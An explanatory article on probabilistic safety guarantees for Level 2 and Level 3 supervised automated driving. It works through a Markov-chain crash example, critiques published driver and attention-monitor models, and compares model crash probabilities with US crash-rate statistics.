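# Probabilistic safety guarantees for driver-supervised automated driving and what they show about real crash rates

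## Background: the supervised car and the meaning of a probabilistic guarantee

In driver-supervised automated driving, a car steers and controls its own speed while a human stays responsible for watching the road, or for taking over when the car asks. A probabilistic safety guarantee for such a car is a crash probability that an algorithm computes from a researcher's mathematical description of the driver, the assistance system and the surrounding traffic. The calculation is exact, but most of the difficulty lies in determining whether the description resembles real driving.

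### Who drives at Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. In *Levels of Automation*, a shorter version for the public, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor"; at Level 3 the system drives and you must be available. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within its service area, so a safety analysis doesn't have to model one.

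An automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, and describes the roles the designers expect the driver and the system to play. SAE International gives the example of someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged. That person is still the driver, but a negligent one. "Level 2" on a specification sheet therefore describes what the driver is supposed to do and is not evidence that drivers do it.

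Level 3 has struggled commercially. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, on sale from March 2024 for 6,000 euros, let drivers do other things on motorways with physically separated lanes at up to 60 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW decided to drop it from the 7 Series with the 2026 facelift, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand. Mercedes had already backed away from its similar Drive Pilot. BMW is now concentrating on "Level 2+", a trade name for more capable partial automation, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Other carmakers are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei and wants to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

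At Level 2, safety depends on the driver, who must act if the car fails to see a stopped lorry. At Level 3 the car watches the road, but the driver must still take back control when the car requests it (a takeover). Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, as described in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021), the car stops itself if the driver does not respond. The paper treats this as a last resort because the car may stop in a motorway lane. In rare cases, such as a mechanical failure, the driver must take over without any request, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association.

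The system and the driver have to be studied together, including how each influences the other, because their mistakes are related. If the system misses one hazard in 10,000 and the driver misses one in 100, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss one in a million, but this holds only if the two kinds of miss are independent. Low sun blinds both cameras and eyes. A system that almost never fails also gives its driver little reason to keep watching. Calinescu and colleagues say that humans find it "extremely difficult" to stay attentive while overseeing automation, and cite accidents involving professional safety drivers as well as ordinary owners.

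### A crash probability worked out by hand

Researchers study the pair mathematically by replacing the person with a driver model, which describes how a driver perceives, decides and acts. Many such models are lists of states, where each state records everything the model tracks at one moment. In the highway model from *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019), a state includes the car's position, lane, speed and acceleration, and the time. A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state.

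An example with four states is enough to show the idea. A Level 2 car is approaching a stopped lorry that its sensors have missed. The driver is either *attentive* or *distracted*, and the episode ends either *safe* or in a *crash*. Each step lasts one second. The probabilities are invented, and the bottom row matters only later.

| In this state | Next: attentive | Next: distracted | Next: safe | Next: crash |
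|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Distracted, no alert | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Distracted, with alert | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.03 |

An attentive driver usually notices the lorry and brakes, but one time in ten looks away first. A distracted driver may look up, stay distracted, or hit the lorry. Once the model reaches *safe* or *crash*, it stays there.

Write *a* for the probability of ever crashing when the driver starts out attentive, and *d* for the same probability when the driver starts out distracted. With no alert, the first two rows of the table give two equations:

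*a* = 0.10 *d*

*d* = 0.50 *a* + 0.45 *d* + 0.05

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *d* = 0.05 *d* + 0.45 *d* + 0.05, so *d* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.01. A driver who begins this episode attentive has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing, counting every possible sequence of glances away and back, however long.

That calculation is a small example of probabilistic model checking, in which an algorithm exhaustively computes the probability that a model satisfies a stated property. Real models have far more states, so researchers solve the equations with software such as PRISM, a widely used model checker, but the principle is the same. The method doesn't rely on simulation, so the result has no sampling error.

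Because only the present state counts, a driver in this model who has been distracted for ten seconds is exactly as likely to look up as one who glanced away a second ago. A modeller who finds that implausible can add a state for long distraction, but must then find probabilities for it. Some models use continuous time, with rates instead of probabilities per step. One such model, by Calinescu and colleagues, has attentive, semi-attentive and inattentive drivers. They note that the rates for the car's controller are easy to get by timing its code, while the rates at which people move between levels of attention are much harder to determine.

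In the model so far, the assistance system does nothing. If it can choose between staying silent and sounding an alert whenever the driver is distracted, the bottom row of the table also applies, and the model becomes a Markov decision process. This is a Markov chain in which a controller chooses an action at each step, and the action sets the probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Eiras and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history so far, not only the present state.

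Under the policy "always alert", the second equation becomes *d* = 0.80 *a* + 0.17 *d* + 0.03. The same substitution gives *d* = 0.04 and *a* = 0.004. The alert cuts the crash probability from 1% to 0.4%, and no policy in this model can do better. A model checker finds the best policy automatically, so researchers can use it to design an assistance system as well as check one.

The checker also needs the property in a form it can read. The usual language for this is Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, or PCTL, which adds probabilities to statements about what happens over time. Here is a formula that Eiras and colleagues give as an example:

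P<sub>&lt;0.001</sub> ( ◇ ( ‖x − x<sub>near</sub>‖ < d<sub>safe</sub> ) )

The innermost part of the formula means that the car is closer to its nearest neighbour than the safe distance, the diamond means "at some point", and the P with its subscript means "with probability below 0.001". Together, they mean that the probability of ever coming closer than the safe distance is below one in a thousand. In the lorry example without alerts, the probability of a crash is 0.01, so P<sub>&lt;0.02</sub>(◇ crash) is true and P<sub>&lt;0.001</sub>(◇ crash) is false. PCTL can also set a deadline. In the same example, the probability of a crash within two steps is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005, which is half the probability of a crash at any point.

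The designer chooses which event the formula covers, and coming too close to another car is a different event from hitting it. The resulting probability holds only for given starting conditions. Eiras and colleagues compute theirs for a scenario, which is a traffic situation that specifies the car's initial lane, position and speed, and the initial state of the other vehicle. In the lorry example, the crash probability is ten times higher if the driver is distracted at the start.

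### Three different claims called guarantees

The word "guarantee" covers at least three different claims about a supervised car, and they fail in different ways.

**A worst-case proof** establishes that a collision cannot happen in the model. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), either every possible run of the modelled system meets the requirement, or the algorithm returns a run that breaks it. The result does not depend on how likely each run is. The lorry example fails because *attentive, distracted, crash* is a possible run, and it would still fail if that run happened once in a billion years.

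A car can be proved safe in a model only if the model's assumptions rule out every collision. For example, if two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the rear car always begins to brake within a second of the front car and always brakes at least as hard, a gap of 30 metres is enough to prevent a rear-end collision. It is reasonable to assume this of a computer with working brakes, but not of a person. If the model allows for a driver who never reacts, a car that relies on the driver's reaction cannot be proved safe. This is a large part of why probabilities are appealing when a human is involved.

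**A probability computed on a model**, such as the 0.01 above, accounts for human lapses by assigning them a probability. It is exact only for the inputs used. If the chance of a crash in each distracted second were 0.10 instead of 0.05, with the chance of staying distracted lowered to 0.40 to compensate, the result would rise from 1% to about 1.8%. The calculation cannot show whether 0.05 or 0.10 is correct.

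**A statistical bound** comes from samples. Suppose 300 independent trials of the lorry episode pass without a crash. If the true crash probability were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the tester can report with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1%. The bound always carries a confidence level, and it applies to whatever the tester sampled, so a bound from simulated runs describes the simulator, and one from real drivers in real cars describes similar people and roads.

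Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". A worst-case patterned proof and a computed probability are both abstract guarantees in this sense, because they describe properties of a model. Buyers and regulators want an operational guarantee, which describes the corresponding property of the real car, driver and road. Only the statistical bound can be operational from the outset, and only when the samples come from real driving.

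### Crashes per mile

Safety on real roads is measured by the crash rate, which is the number of crashes of a stated severity per mile driven. The rate depends heavily on which severity is counted. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) has the latest full set of US figures and puts total travel that year at 3.294 trillion miles. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) adds an estimate of crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing or someone outside a motor vehicle, such as a pedestrian, was killed or visibly hurt. The National Safety Council (NSC), a US nonprofit, estimates all crashes, including those not reported to the police. Dividing each count by the miles driven gives the rates.

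| US crashes in 2024 | Number | Per million miles | One crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with unreported ones (NSC) | 13,100,000 | about 4.0 | 250,000 miles |
| Police-reported (NHTSA) | 6,180,241 | 1.88 | 533,000 miles |
| Vehicle towed or person outside hurt (NHTSA) | 2,879,549 | 0.87 | 1.1 million miles |
| Injury, not fatal (NHTSA) | 1,676,700 | 0.51 | 2.0 million miles |
| Fatal (NHTSA) | 36,297 | 0.011 | 91 million miles |

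Police-reported crashes are about 170 times as common as fatal ones. Comparing a carmaker's count of serious crashes with the national count of police-reported crashes will make any car look safer than it is.

The number of crashes per mile understates how often a driver is in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to NHTSA figures that NSC reproduces, the 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved 10.9 million drivers. Drivers were therefore in a crash about 3.3 times per million miles, or once every 300,000 miles. This rate is the fairer comparison for a carmaker that counts every crash its cars are in.

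More recent figures exist only for deaths, which run slightly higher than fatal crashes because some crashes kill several people. In 2024 there were 1.19 deaths and 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) projects a rate of 1.10 deaths for 2025. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That figure may understate the full-year rate, because the early months of a year tend to be safer. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year.

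There is no single human crash rate for an automated car to beat. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Mississippi had 1.60 road deaths per 100 million miles and Minnesota had 0.47. These averages also include every kind of driver, and crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024. A car that matches the national average is therefore much more dangerous than a sober, careful driver on a Minnesota motorway.

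The 0.01 from the lorry example is a probability per episode, for an invented driver and a chosen starting point, while the national figures count crashes per mile across all drivers and places. Even a tighter bound of one in a thousand would allow 1,000 crashes per million miles if it applied to a situation that came up every mile, and police now record fewer than two. If the situation came up once in a driver's lifetime, crashes within the same bound would add little to the overall rate. How, then, does a crash probability computed on a model of a driver and an assistance system relate to how often the real pair will crash?

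## Probabilities computed on models of drivers

What a probability computed on a driver model shows about real crash rates depends on the source of the model's parameters, which researchers have taken from simulator recordings, a theory of human cognition and their own judgement. It also depends on whether the modelled person is driving or supervising a car that drives itself.

### Steering recorded in a simulator

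*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) presents models of individual drivers built from their behavior in a driving simulator. The volunteers drove four courses while a Kinect camera tracked their arms, and the researchers collected a little over an hour of training data. A phone app distracted the volunteers by prompting them to answer a call or a text while driving. The simulated car had no automation, so the models describe only unassisted driving.

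The recordings included the steering angle every 30 milliseconds. For each moment, the researchers also had a description of the next four seconds of road (edges, curvature, obstacles, and the car's distance from the middle of its lane) and the positions of the driver's wrists, elbows and shoulders over the past two seconds. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar data points, sorted the moments into 50 kinds of road situation and then split each kind into three by posture, giving 150 clusters.

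To predict what a driver will do in a given cluster, Sadigh and colleagues look up what that person did in the 1.2 seconds after each recorded moment, a span comparable to human reaction time. They feed the recorded steering into a simplified model of a car doing 60 mph to see where the car ends up. If 80 of 100 paths stay in the right-hand lane, 15 end in the left-hand lane and 5 leave the road, those three outcomes get probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Joining clusters end to end gives a Markov chain for a whole manoeuvre, in this case a straight, a right-hand bend, a left-hand bend and another straight, with or without an obstacle before the first bend.

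The main property was the probability of leaving the road before the end of the manoeuvre. The checker computed it once for a driver who is attentive throughout, with both hands on the wheel, and once for a driver who holds a phone or texts throughout. Three other properties concerned style: finishing without swerving, without leaving the right-hand lane, and without braking.

Sadigh and colleagues report results for three people as plotted ranges. Distraction raised the probability of leaving the road for all three, by differing amounts, and so did the obstacle. One driver often drifted into the left-hand lane, and another hardly ever braked. The researchers conclude that the method can "correctly predict quantitative information about driver behavior", but they compare the model's outputs only with one another, not with new drives by the same people. They also estimate the probability of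 leaving the road, which is not the same as the probability of crashing.

Each probability in the chain is an estimate from limited recordings, so Sadigh and colleagues let it vary within a set of values. The checker then finds the highest and lowest answers that values from these sets can produce. This improves on the hand calculation in the lorry example, which treated an input of 0.05 as exact. Whether the method works depends on how wide the sets are.

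The simpler kind of set is an interval. If a share *p* of the recorded paths did something, and the researcher has a "confidence level" CL between 0 and 1 in the measurements, the interval is

[ CL × *p*, (2 − CL) × *p* ]

With *p* = 0.05 and CL = 0.95, the formula's interval runs from 0.0475 to 0.0525. The formula doesn't include the number of recordings, so more data never narrows the interval. It is the same whether 1 of 20 paths leaves the road or 1,000 of 20,000 do. A standard 95% confidence interval for 1 in 20 runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. A standard interval as narrow as the formula's would require about 29,000 recorded paths.

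One in 20 isn't an unfair example either. An hour of driving contains 3,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, which is 20 per cluster if they are evenly spread. (Overlapping windows would give more paths, but they wouldn't be independent.)

Events that never occurred in the recordings are a worse problem. If no path in a cluster left the road, *p* is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, whatever the confidence level. Leaving the road from that cluster is then impossible in the model. But 20 trials in which no path left the road are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true probability of almost 14%. Since crashes are rare, an hour of recording will usually contain none, so a model built this way has the narrowest intervals for the events with the least data.

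The other kind of set does better. Sadigh and colleagues call it the likelihood model, and it admits every list of probabilities under which the recorded data would be nearly as likely as under the best fit. In symbols, it keeps the probabilities *f<sub>i</sub>* for which

Σ *h<sub>i</sub>* log *f<sub>i</sub>* ≥ β

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is how often the driver went to next state *i*, and a lower threshold β means more uncertainty. When the *h<sub>i</sub>* are counts, the set does narrow as data accumulates, and it leaves room for events that nobody has yet seen. The researchers found that ignoring uncertainty gave answers that were potentially too optimistic, and that intervals could be too pessimistic. They preferred the likelihood model as a compromise.

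The paper chooses β using the formula CL = 1 − F(2(β<sub>max</sub> − β)), where β<sub>max</sub> is the value for the best fit and F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution. Under standard large-sample theory, however, the chance that the resulting set contains the true probabilities is F(2(β<sub>max</sub> − β)), so a set labelled 95% by the printed formula would contain them only about 5% of the time. For a cluster with 300 recorded paths, none of which left the road, this set allows a probability of leaving the road of up to about 0.06%, while a conventional 95% set allows up to about 1.3%. The plotted results fit this reading, because the probability of leaving the road falls as CL rises, whereas a higher confidence level should widen the range and raise its upper end. The comparison between attentive and distracted driving still holds, but the ranges are probably much too narrow to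 serve as bounds.

The model also fixes the driver's attention for the whole manoeuvre, so a driver who is texting at the start is still texting at the end. Sadigh and colleagues leave changes of attention to future work, along with combining the driver model with a model of a controller.

### A driver built from a theory of cognition

A theory of how people drive can, in principle, cover situations that no volunteer met in the simulator. Eiras and colleagues used a model of a person driving on a multilane highway, which Dario Salvucci published in 2006. Salvucci built it in ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational), a framework for simulating human thought that the psychologist John R. Anderson first presented in 1983. ACT-R represents human abilities, such as recalling facts and moving the hands, and their limits, such as fading memory.

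Salvucci's driver runs through three activities in a cycle. In *control*, the driver steers by watching a point 10 metres ahead and another further up the road, and adjusts speed according to the headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed. The change in acceleration at each step is

Δ*a* = *k*<sub>car</sub> Δ*h* + *k*<sub>follow</sub> (*h* − *h*<sub>follow</sub>) Δ*t*

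where *h* is the headway, *h*<sub>follow</sub> is the headway the driver likes to keep, and the two *k*s set how strongly the driver reacts. If the headway is shrinking, or is already too short, the driver eases off. In *monitoring*, the driver occasionally glances ahead or behind in one of the lanes and commits what is there to memory. In *decision making*, the driver pulls out to overtake once the headway drops below a threshold, if memory and a last look suggest that the other lane is clear.

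That model is too big to check exhaustively. Eiras's master's thesis on the same project, *To Err is Human* (2018), estimates that a fine grid of road positions would need about 6.9 billion states for the control part alone. He therefore simulated lane changes in advance, stored the outcomes in a table, and had the Markov chain jump from the start of a lane change to its end. One of the resulting models, for 500 metres of road, had only 257 states.

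The saving came at a price. Eiras judged that putting the driver's memory and glances into the chain directly would make it intractable, and replaced them with a formula. When the driver is behind a slower car in the right-hand lane, the probability of deciding to pull out, at each decision, is

P(change lane) = e<sup>−α*h*</sup>

The shorter the headway, the more likely the driver is to pull out. The parameter α describes the type of driver, and Eiras sets it to 1 for aggressive, 0.6 for average and 0.4 for cautious. These drivers pull out with probabilities of 0.14, 0.30 and 0.45 respectively at two seconds of headway, and 0.37, 0.55 and 0.67 at one second. An aggressive driver in this model therefore tends to pull out later. A separate formula gives the probability of returning to the right-hand lane, which increases as the overtaken car falls behind.

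The other human weakness in the model is perception noise, a random, normally distributed error in the driver's estimate of the distance to the car in front. The modellers average the lane-change probability over all the distances the driver might perceive, so a driver 50 metres back sometimes behaves like one 40 or 60 metres back.

Eiras and colleagues say researchers could estimate the parameters of these rules from data on real drivers. Nobody had done so for this model, and Eiras states that the project used no real-world data. Salvucci had used such data to improve and validate his original driver model, but that model follows a fixed rule for overtaking. The exponential formula and the three driver types are additions to it.

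### A crash probability of 0.489

The published example starts with the driver travelling at 25 m/s (56 mph) in the right-hand lane, 50 metres behind a car moving at a steady 15 m/s. The two-lane road is 500 metres long and has no other traffic. For the driver alone, PRISM computes a crash probability of 0.489.

Eiras and colleagues explain this high figure by the speed difference and by human constraints "such as memory decay, distraction and limited motor performance". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the chain they checked, because none of its states records what the driver remembers or whether they are distracted. The chain represents human fallibility only through the misjudged distance, the random timing of the overtake and the control rules.

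The modelled driver crashes about half the time, but some arithmetic suggests that this is due more to the model than to the situation. A car closing on another at a speed *u* from a distance *D* can avoid it by braking steadily at *u*²/(2*D*). Here that is 10²/(2 × 50), or 1 m/s², which is gentle braking. The lane alongside is also empty, so an attentive driver would hardly call this an emergency.

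The thesis gives more examples, all without assistance. The values in this table's braking column come from applying the same formula to the starting conditions, and the crash probabilities are from Eiras.

| Driver type | Own speed | Car in front | Gap | Steady braking needed | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31 m/s | 29 m/s | 52 m | 0.04 m/s² | 0.019 |
| Aggressive | 19 m/s | 16 m/s | 81 m | 0.06 m/s² | 0.607 |
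| Aggressive | 27 m/s | 22 m/s | 66 m | 0.2 m/s² | 0.302 |
| Cautious | 28 m/s | 21 m/s | 38 m | 0.6 m/s² | 0.160 |
| Aggressive | 28 m/s | 17 m/s | 43 m | 1.4 m/s² | 0.712 |
| Average | 33 m/s | 15 m/s | 35 m | 4.6 m/s² | 1 |

The second row is the oddest. An aggressive driver 81 metres behind a slightly slower car crashes six times in ten, even though lifting off the accelerator would prevent it. Real drivers close on slower cars many times in a journey, so anyone with these odds would crash within a day of motorway driving. The last row is easier to explain. The cars in the thesis can't brake harder than 2 m/s², so a situation that calls for 4.6 m/s² ends in a crash if the driver stays in lane. A real car on a dry road can brake much harder than that.

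PRISM computes exact probabilities from the tables it is given, but in the thesis version those tables contain sampling error. Eiras filled the tables of lane changes and speed adjustments by running 100 noisy simulations for each entry and averaging the results. If none of the 100 simulations ends in a crash, the true crash probability could still be as high as 3%.

### What a suggestion is worth

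In the Markov decision process, the assistance system can suggest that the driver change lanes, stay in the lane or slow down. It can also act on the car directly, but only by adding a correction to what the driver is doing. In the thesis, it can add at most 1 m/s² of acceleration or braking and choose among three ways of steering through a lane change. PRISM searches for the policy that makes a crash least likely. In the published example, the best policy lowers the crash probability from 0.489 to 0.242.

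How much a suggestion achieves depends on a compliance parameter, γ, which runs from 0 for a driver who ignores all advice to 1 for one who always obeys. If the driver would have changed lanes with probability *p*, then after the suggestion "change lanes" the probability is

γ + (1 − γ)*p*

and after "stay in this lane" it is (1 − γ)*p*. Take a driver with *p* = 0.30 and γ = 0.1. Advice to move raises the probability of moving to 0.37, and advice to stay lowers it to 0.27. The same γ applies to every suggestion and every situation, including the tenth unnecessary warning of the morning.

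In Eiras's thesis, the crash probability depends heavily on the driver's compliance, γ. In a test with an aggressive driver doing 30 m/s, 50 metres behind a car doing 22 m/s, a fully compliant driver never crashes. With γ = 0.1, the crash probability is at least 0.294 if the system only makes suggestions. It falls to about 0.21 when the system also corrects acceleration, and to about 0.14 when it corrects steering as well. Eiras calls full compliance unrealistic and chose 0.1 for his tests, but he had no measurements of drivers to support 0.1 over 0.05 or 0.5. Eiras and colleagues do not state which values of α, noise and γ produced the published drop from 0.489 to 0.242, so a reader cannot tell how much of it depends on a cooperative driver.

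They also ran 100 scenarios with randomly chosen speeds and distances. The quartiles of the crash probability (the values that divide the 100 results into four equal groups) were all lower with the assistance system than without it. They did the same for the probability of reaching the end of the road within 21 seconds without crashing, and those quartiles were all higher with the system. This matters because a system that only minimises crashes may simply slow the car down.

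But the model was almost bound to show some improvement. Suppose the system suggests "change lanes" with probability *p* and "stay" the rest of the time. The driver then changes lanes with probability *p* overall, as if the system weren't there, whatever the value of γ. So as long as the system can also leave speed and steering alone, the best policy can never be worse than having no system. The model also has no state in which a suggestion startles the driver, takes their eyes off the road or teaches them to stop looking for themselves. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative, and it depends on α, the noise and γ.

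The 100 scenarios were drawn uniformly within fixed ranges, so a rare near-emergency counts as much as an everyday approach. Checking every possible starting condition is impractical, because Eiras counts 600,000 of them, which would take 2,083 days at five minutes each. The assistance system slows the checking by enlarging the model, in one scenario from 334 states to 209,143.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the assumption of a predictable car in front unrealistic on a large scale, though reasonable for short stretches of highway. They leave validating the results and testing the assumptions about drivers against data to future work, and say that deployment becomes possible once the models are accurate. In their title, "correct by construction" means that the assistance policy is the best one for the modelled driver.

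### Keeping a supervising driver attentive

In both of those studies, the driver is driving the car rather than supervising it. The main danger with a supervising driver is lost attention, which Calinescu and colleagues worked on in the project Safe-SCAD (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving). Their car has conditional automation (Level 3) of the kind that the United Nations lane-keeping rules allow, and their controller determines when to alert the driver and when to slow the car.

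Eye-tracking glasses follow the driver's gaze, and a smartwatch measures heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these signals and data from the car to predict how the driver would respond to a takeover request. A simple rule combines the prediction with the car's speed and labels the driver attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses alerts and a speed, and the process repeats.

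DeepTake predicted with 96% accuracy whether the driver would respond, with 93% accuracy how long the takeover would take, and with 83% accuracy how well the driver would then handle the car. Calinescu and colleagues consider this accurate enough because a Level 3 car can stop itself as a fallback. They list Level 2, where there may be no such fallback, as a future extension.

The planning step uses a continuous-time Markov chain to model the driver, the alerts and the speed. The example has three levels of attentiveness, two alerts that can each be on or off, two speeds, and a marker for whether the controller is active, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 states. Whenever the driver is not fully attentive, the controller chooses one of eight combinations of alerts and speed. It needs a choice for each of 16 situations (two levels of inattention times the eight combinations that may already be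 in force), so there are 8<sup>16</sup>, or about 10<sup>14</sup>, possible controllers.

There are too many possible controllers for any computer to check one by one in reasonable time. EvoChecker instead searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the better candidates. For each candidate it tries, a model checker computes values that are exact for the model. The search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer, but there is no proof that it found the best controllers.

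The "best" controller is judged on three quantities, each totalled over four hours of driving: nuisance to the driver from alerts, progress with the journey, and risk. These conflict, since constant alerts keep the driver awake but are a nuisance, and slowing down reduces risk but delays the journey. EvoChecker therefore returns a range of Pareto-optimal controllers, meaning that none of the three quantities can improve without another getting worse, and someone has to choose among them.

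The "risk" figure is a score, not the probability of a crash, because the chain contains no crash. The designer assigns points per unit of time to each combination of attentiveness and speed, plus points for an emergency stop, and the model checker computes the expected total. The designer's choice of points can decide which controller looks safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controller A leaves the driver inattentive for 10 minutes of a trip and semi-attentive for another 10, while controller B leaves the driver inattentive for 5 minutes and semi-attentive for 45. Ignoring speed and emergency stops, B gets the lower risk score only if an inattentive minute carries more than seven times as many points as a semi-attentive one.

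| Points per minute (semi-attentive / inattentive) | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 / 10 | 110 | 95 |

A is safer with the first set of points, and B is safer with the second. The method provides no way to determine which set is right. That would require knowing how much more often an inattentive supervisor crashes than a semi-attentive one, which is close to the question the analysis was supposed to answer.

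The chain also requires the rates at which drivers move between levels of attention, for every combination of alerts and speed. Three levels and eight combinations require up to 48 rates. Calinescu and colleagues suggest taking them from published studies, experiments, or recorders in customers' cars, whose data could also be used to tailor the controller to one driver. They report that the experiments they reviewed contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. As in the lorry example, the rates don't depend on how long the driver has been in the current state, so a driver in this model doesn't become more likely to lose attention as a monotonous drive continues.

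### When the attention monitor is wrong

The 2021 controller responds to the driver's label, and its chain has no way for the label to be wrong. A small change to the lorry example shows why that matters. With an alert whenever the driver was distracted, an initially attentive driver had a 0.4% chance of crashing, compared with 1% with no alerts. Now suppose that the car notices distraction only 80% of the time. In each distracted second, the probabilities become a blend of four parts "with alert" and one part "no alert":

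*d* = 0.74 *a* + 0.226 *d* + 0.034

Since *a* is still 0.10 *d*, this gives *d* = 0.049 and *a* = 0.0049. The chance of a crash is 0.49%, so the alerts are only slightly less beneficial with the faulty monitor.

This assumes that the monitor gets a new chance every second to notice inattention. If the monitor instead fails throughout the episode for one driver in five, perhaps because of their sunglasses, those drivers get no alerts and their crash probability is the full 1%, which raises the average to 0.52%. The difference is small here only because the episode is short and alerts are only moderately effective.

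Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, add the monitor's errors to the model. They start with a chain that assumes perfect perception, then run the neural network on test data to count how often it mistakes each level of attentiveness for each of the others. They turn these counts into probabilities in an enlarged chain. Separate counts are more useful than a single accuracy figure because mistaking an inattentive driver for an attentive one is much more dangerous than the reverse.

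They also run two checks on every prediction to identify when the network may be wrong. The first tests whether the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. The second tests whether a slightly different input would have changed the label. Predictions that pass are more often right, so the controller can respond differently to a reliable "attentive" label than to a doubtful one. The confidence check takes 0.2 milliseconds, and both together take about 110. This is fast enough, since the United Nations rules allow 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable.

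The test case was a 45-minute trip with three kinds of alert and upper limits on the total risk and nuisance scores. For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. None met both limits, and their results in the enlarged model differed from what their designers would have expected. Controllers designed to account for the network's errors met the limits, and those that used the confidence check came closest to what a perfect monitor would allow. Adding the second check improved them only slightly.

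This is good evidence that a guarantee which ignores the attention monitor's mistakes can fail even within the model, but it is weaker evidence about people. Risk is still a score with a limit of 100, not a crash probability. The network's data came from volunteers in a driving simulator, with 60% used for training, 15% for calibration and 25% for testing. But the researchers used the Markov chain to predict how drivers would react to the alerts. The 2021 paper described plans for a simulator study of the complete system, and the 2024 evaluation calls the driver application a proof of concept.

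Calinescu and colleagues also say their guarantees hold only for the operating conditions they assumed, and only if the test data represents those conditions. If it doesn't, the method can produce controllers that break the limits they are supposed to satisfy. Their example is a camera system trained in summer that is still in use when snow has changed the landscape. They propose software that detects such a change during operation and triggers a redesign with new data, but they have not built it. For a driver monitor, the change could come from the driver, who may be more tired, more used to the alerts or more trusting of the car than the volunteers were in the simulator.

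## From a scenario probability to crashes per mile

Suppose drivers cover *M* miles and meet scenario *i* on *n<sub>i</sub>* occasions, and a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of those occasions ends in a crash. The total number of crashes is the sum of *n<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>* over all scenarios. Dividing by *M* gives the crash-rate identity

crash rate = Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*

where λ<sub>*i*</sub> is how often scenario *i* occurs per mile. The scenarios don't have to be independent of one another, because average counts add up regardless. But every crash must belong to exactly one scenario, and *p<sub>i</sub>* must be an average over the real mix of drivers and cases within that scenario. Model checking supplies only *p*, and often for a single case.

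BMW used a version of the identity for its Level 3 system. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) multiply the rate of a scenario by three probabilities: that the system misbehaves in it, that the misbehaviour leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. The scenario rate can come from customers' cars, and the injury probability can come from accident statistics and crash simulations. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can claim to find every hazardous scenario, and the calculated rate leaves out crashes in any scenario that was not identified.

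The frequencies always come from outside the model. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) lists two such inputs: how often each type of scenario occurs, and how likely each specific case is within that type. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a study by de Gelder and colleagues that took its frequencies from recorded drives by experienced drivers on a prescribed route. These drivers may meet different situations from novices elsewhere. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes continuously collecting data from cars on the road instead.

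Engineers can also use the identity in reverse, to turn a tolerated accident rate into a target for the car. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) calculates the allowed probability of hitting a pedestrian in an encounter by dividing the average time between encounters by the tolerated time between accidents. The paper assumes 10,000 hours between encounters on 70 km/h urban roads. With a hypothetical tolerance of one accident in a billion hours, the car may hit a pedestrian in one encounter out of 100,000. If encounters actually happen every 1,000 hours, a car that exactly meets this target will have ten times the tolerated number of accidents.

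### 489 crashes per million miles

Eiras and colleagues computed a crash probability of 0.489 for an unassisted driver 50 metres behind a car going 10 m/s slower. If real drivers met that scenario once every 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times per million miles, the identity would give 1,000 × 0.489 = 489 crashes per million miles from it alone.

Real drivers have far fewer crashes from all causes together, on any of the published counts.

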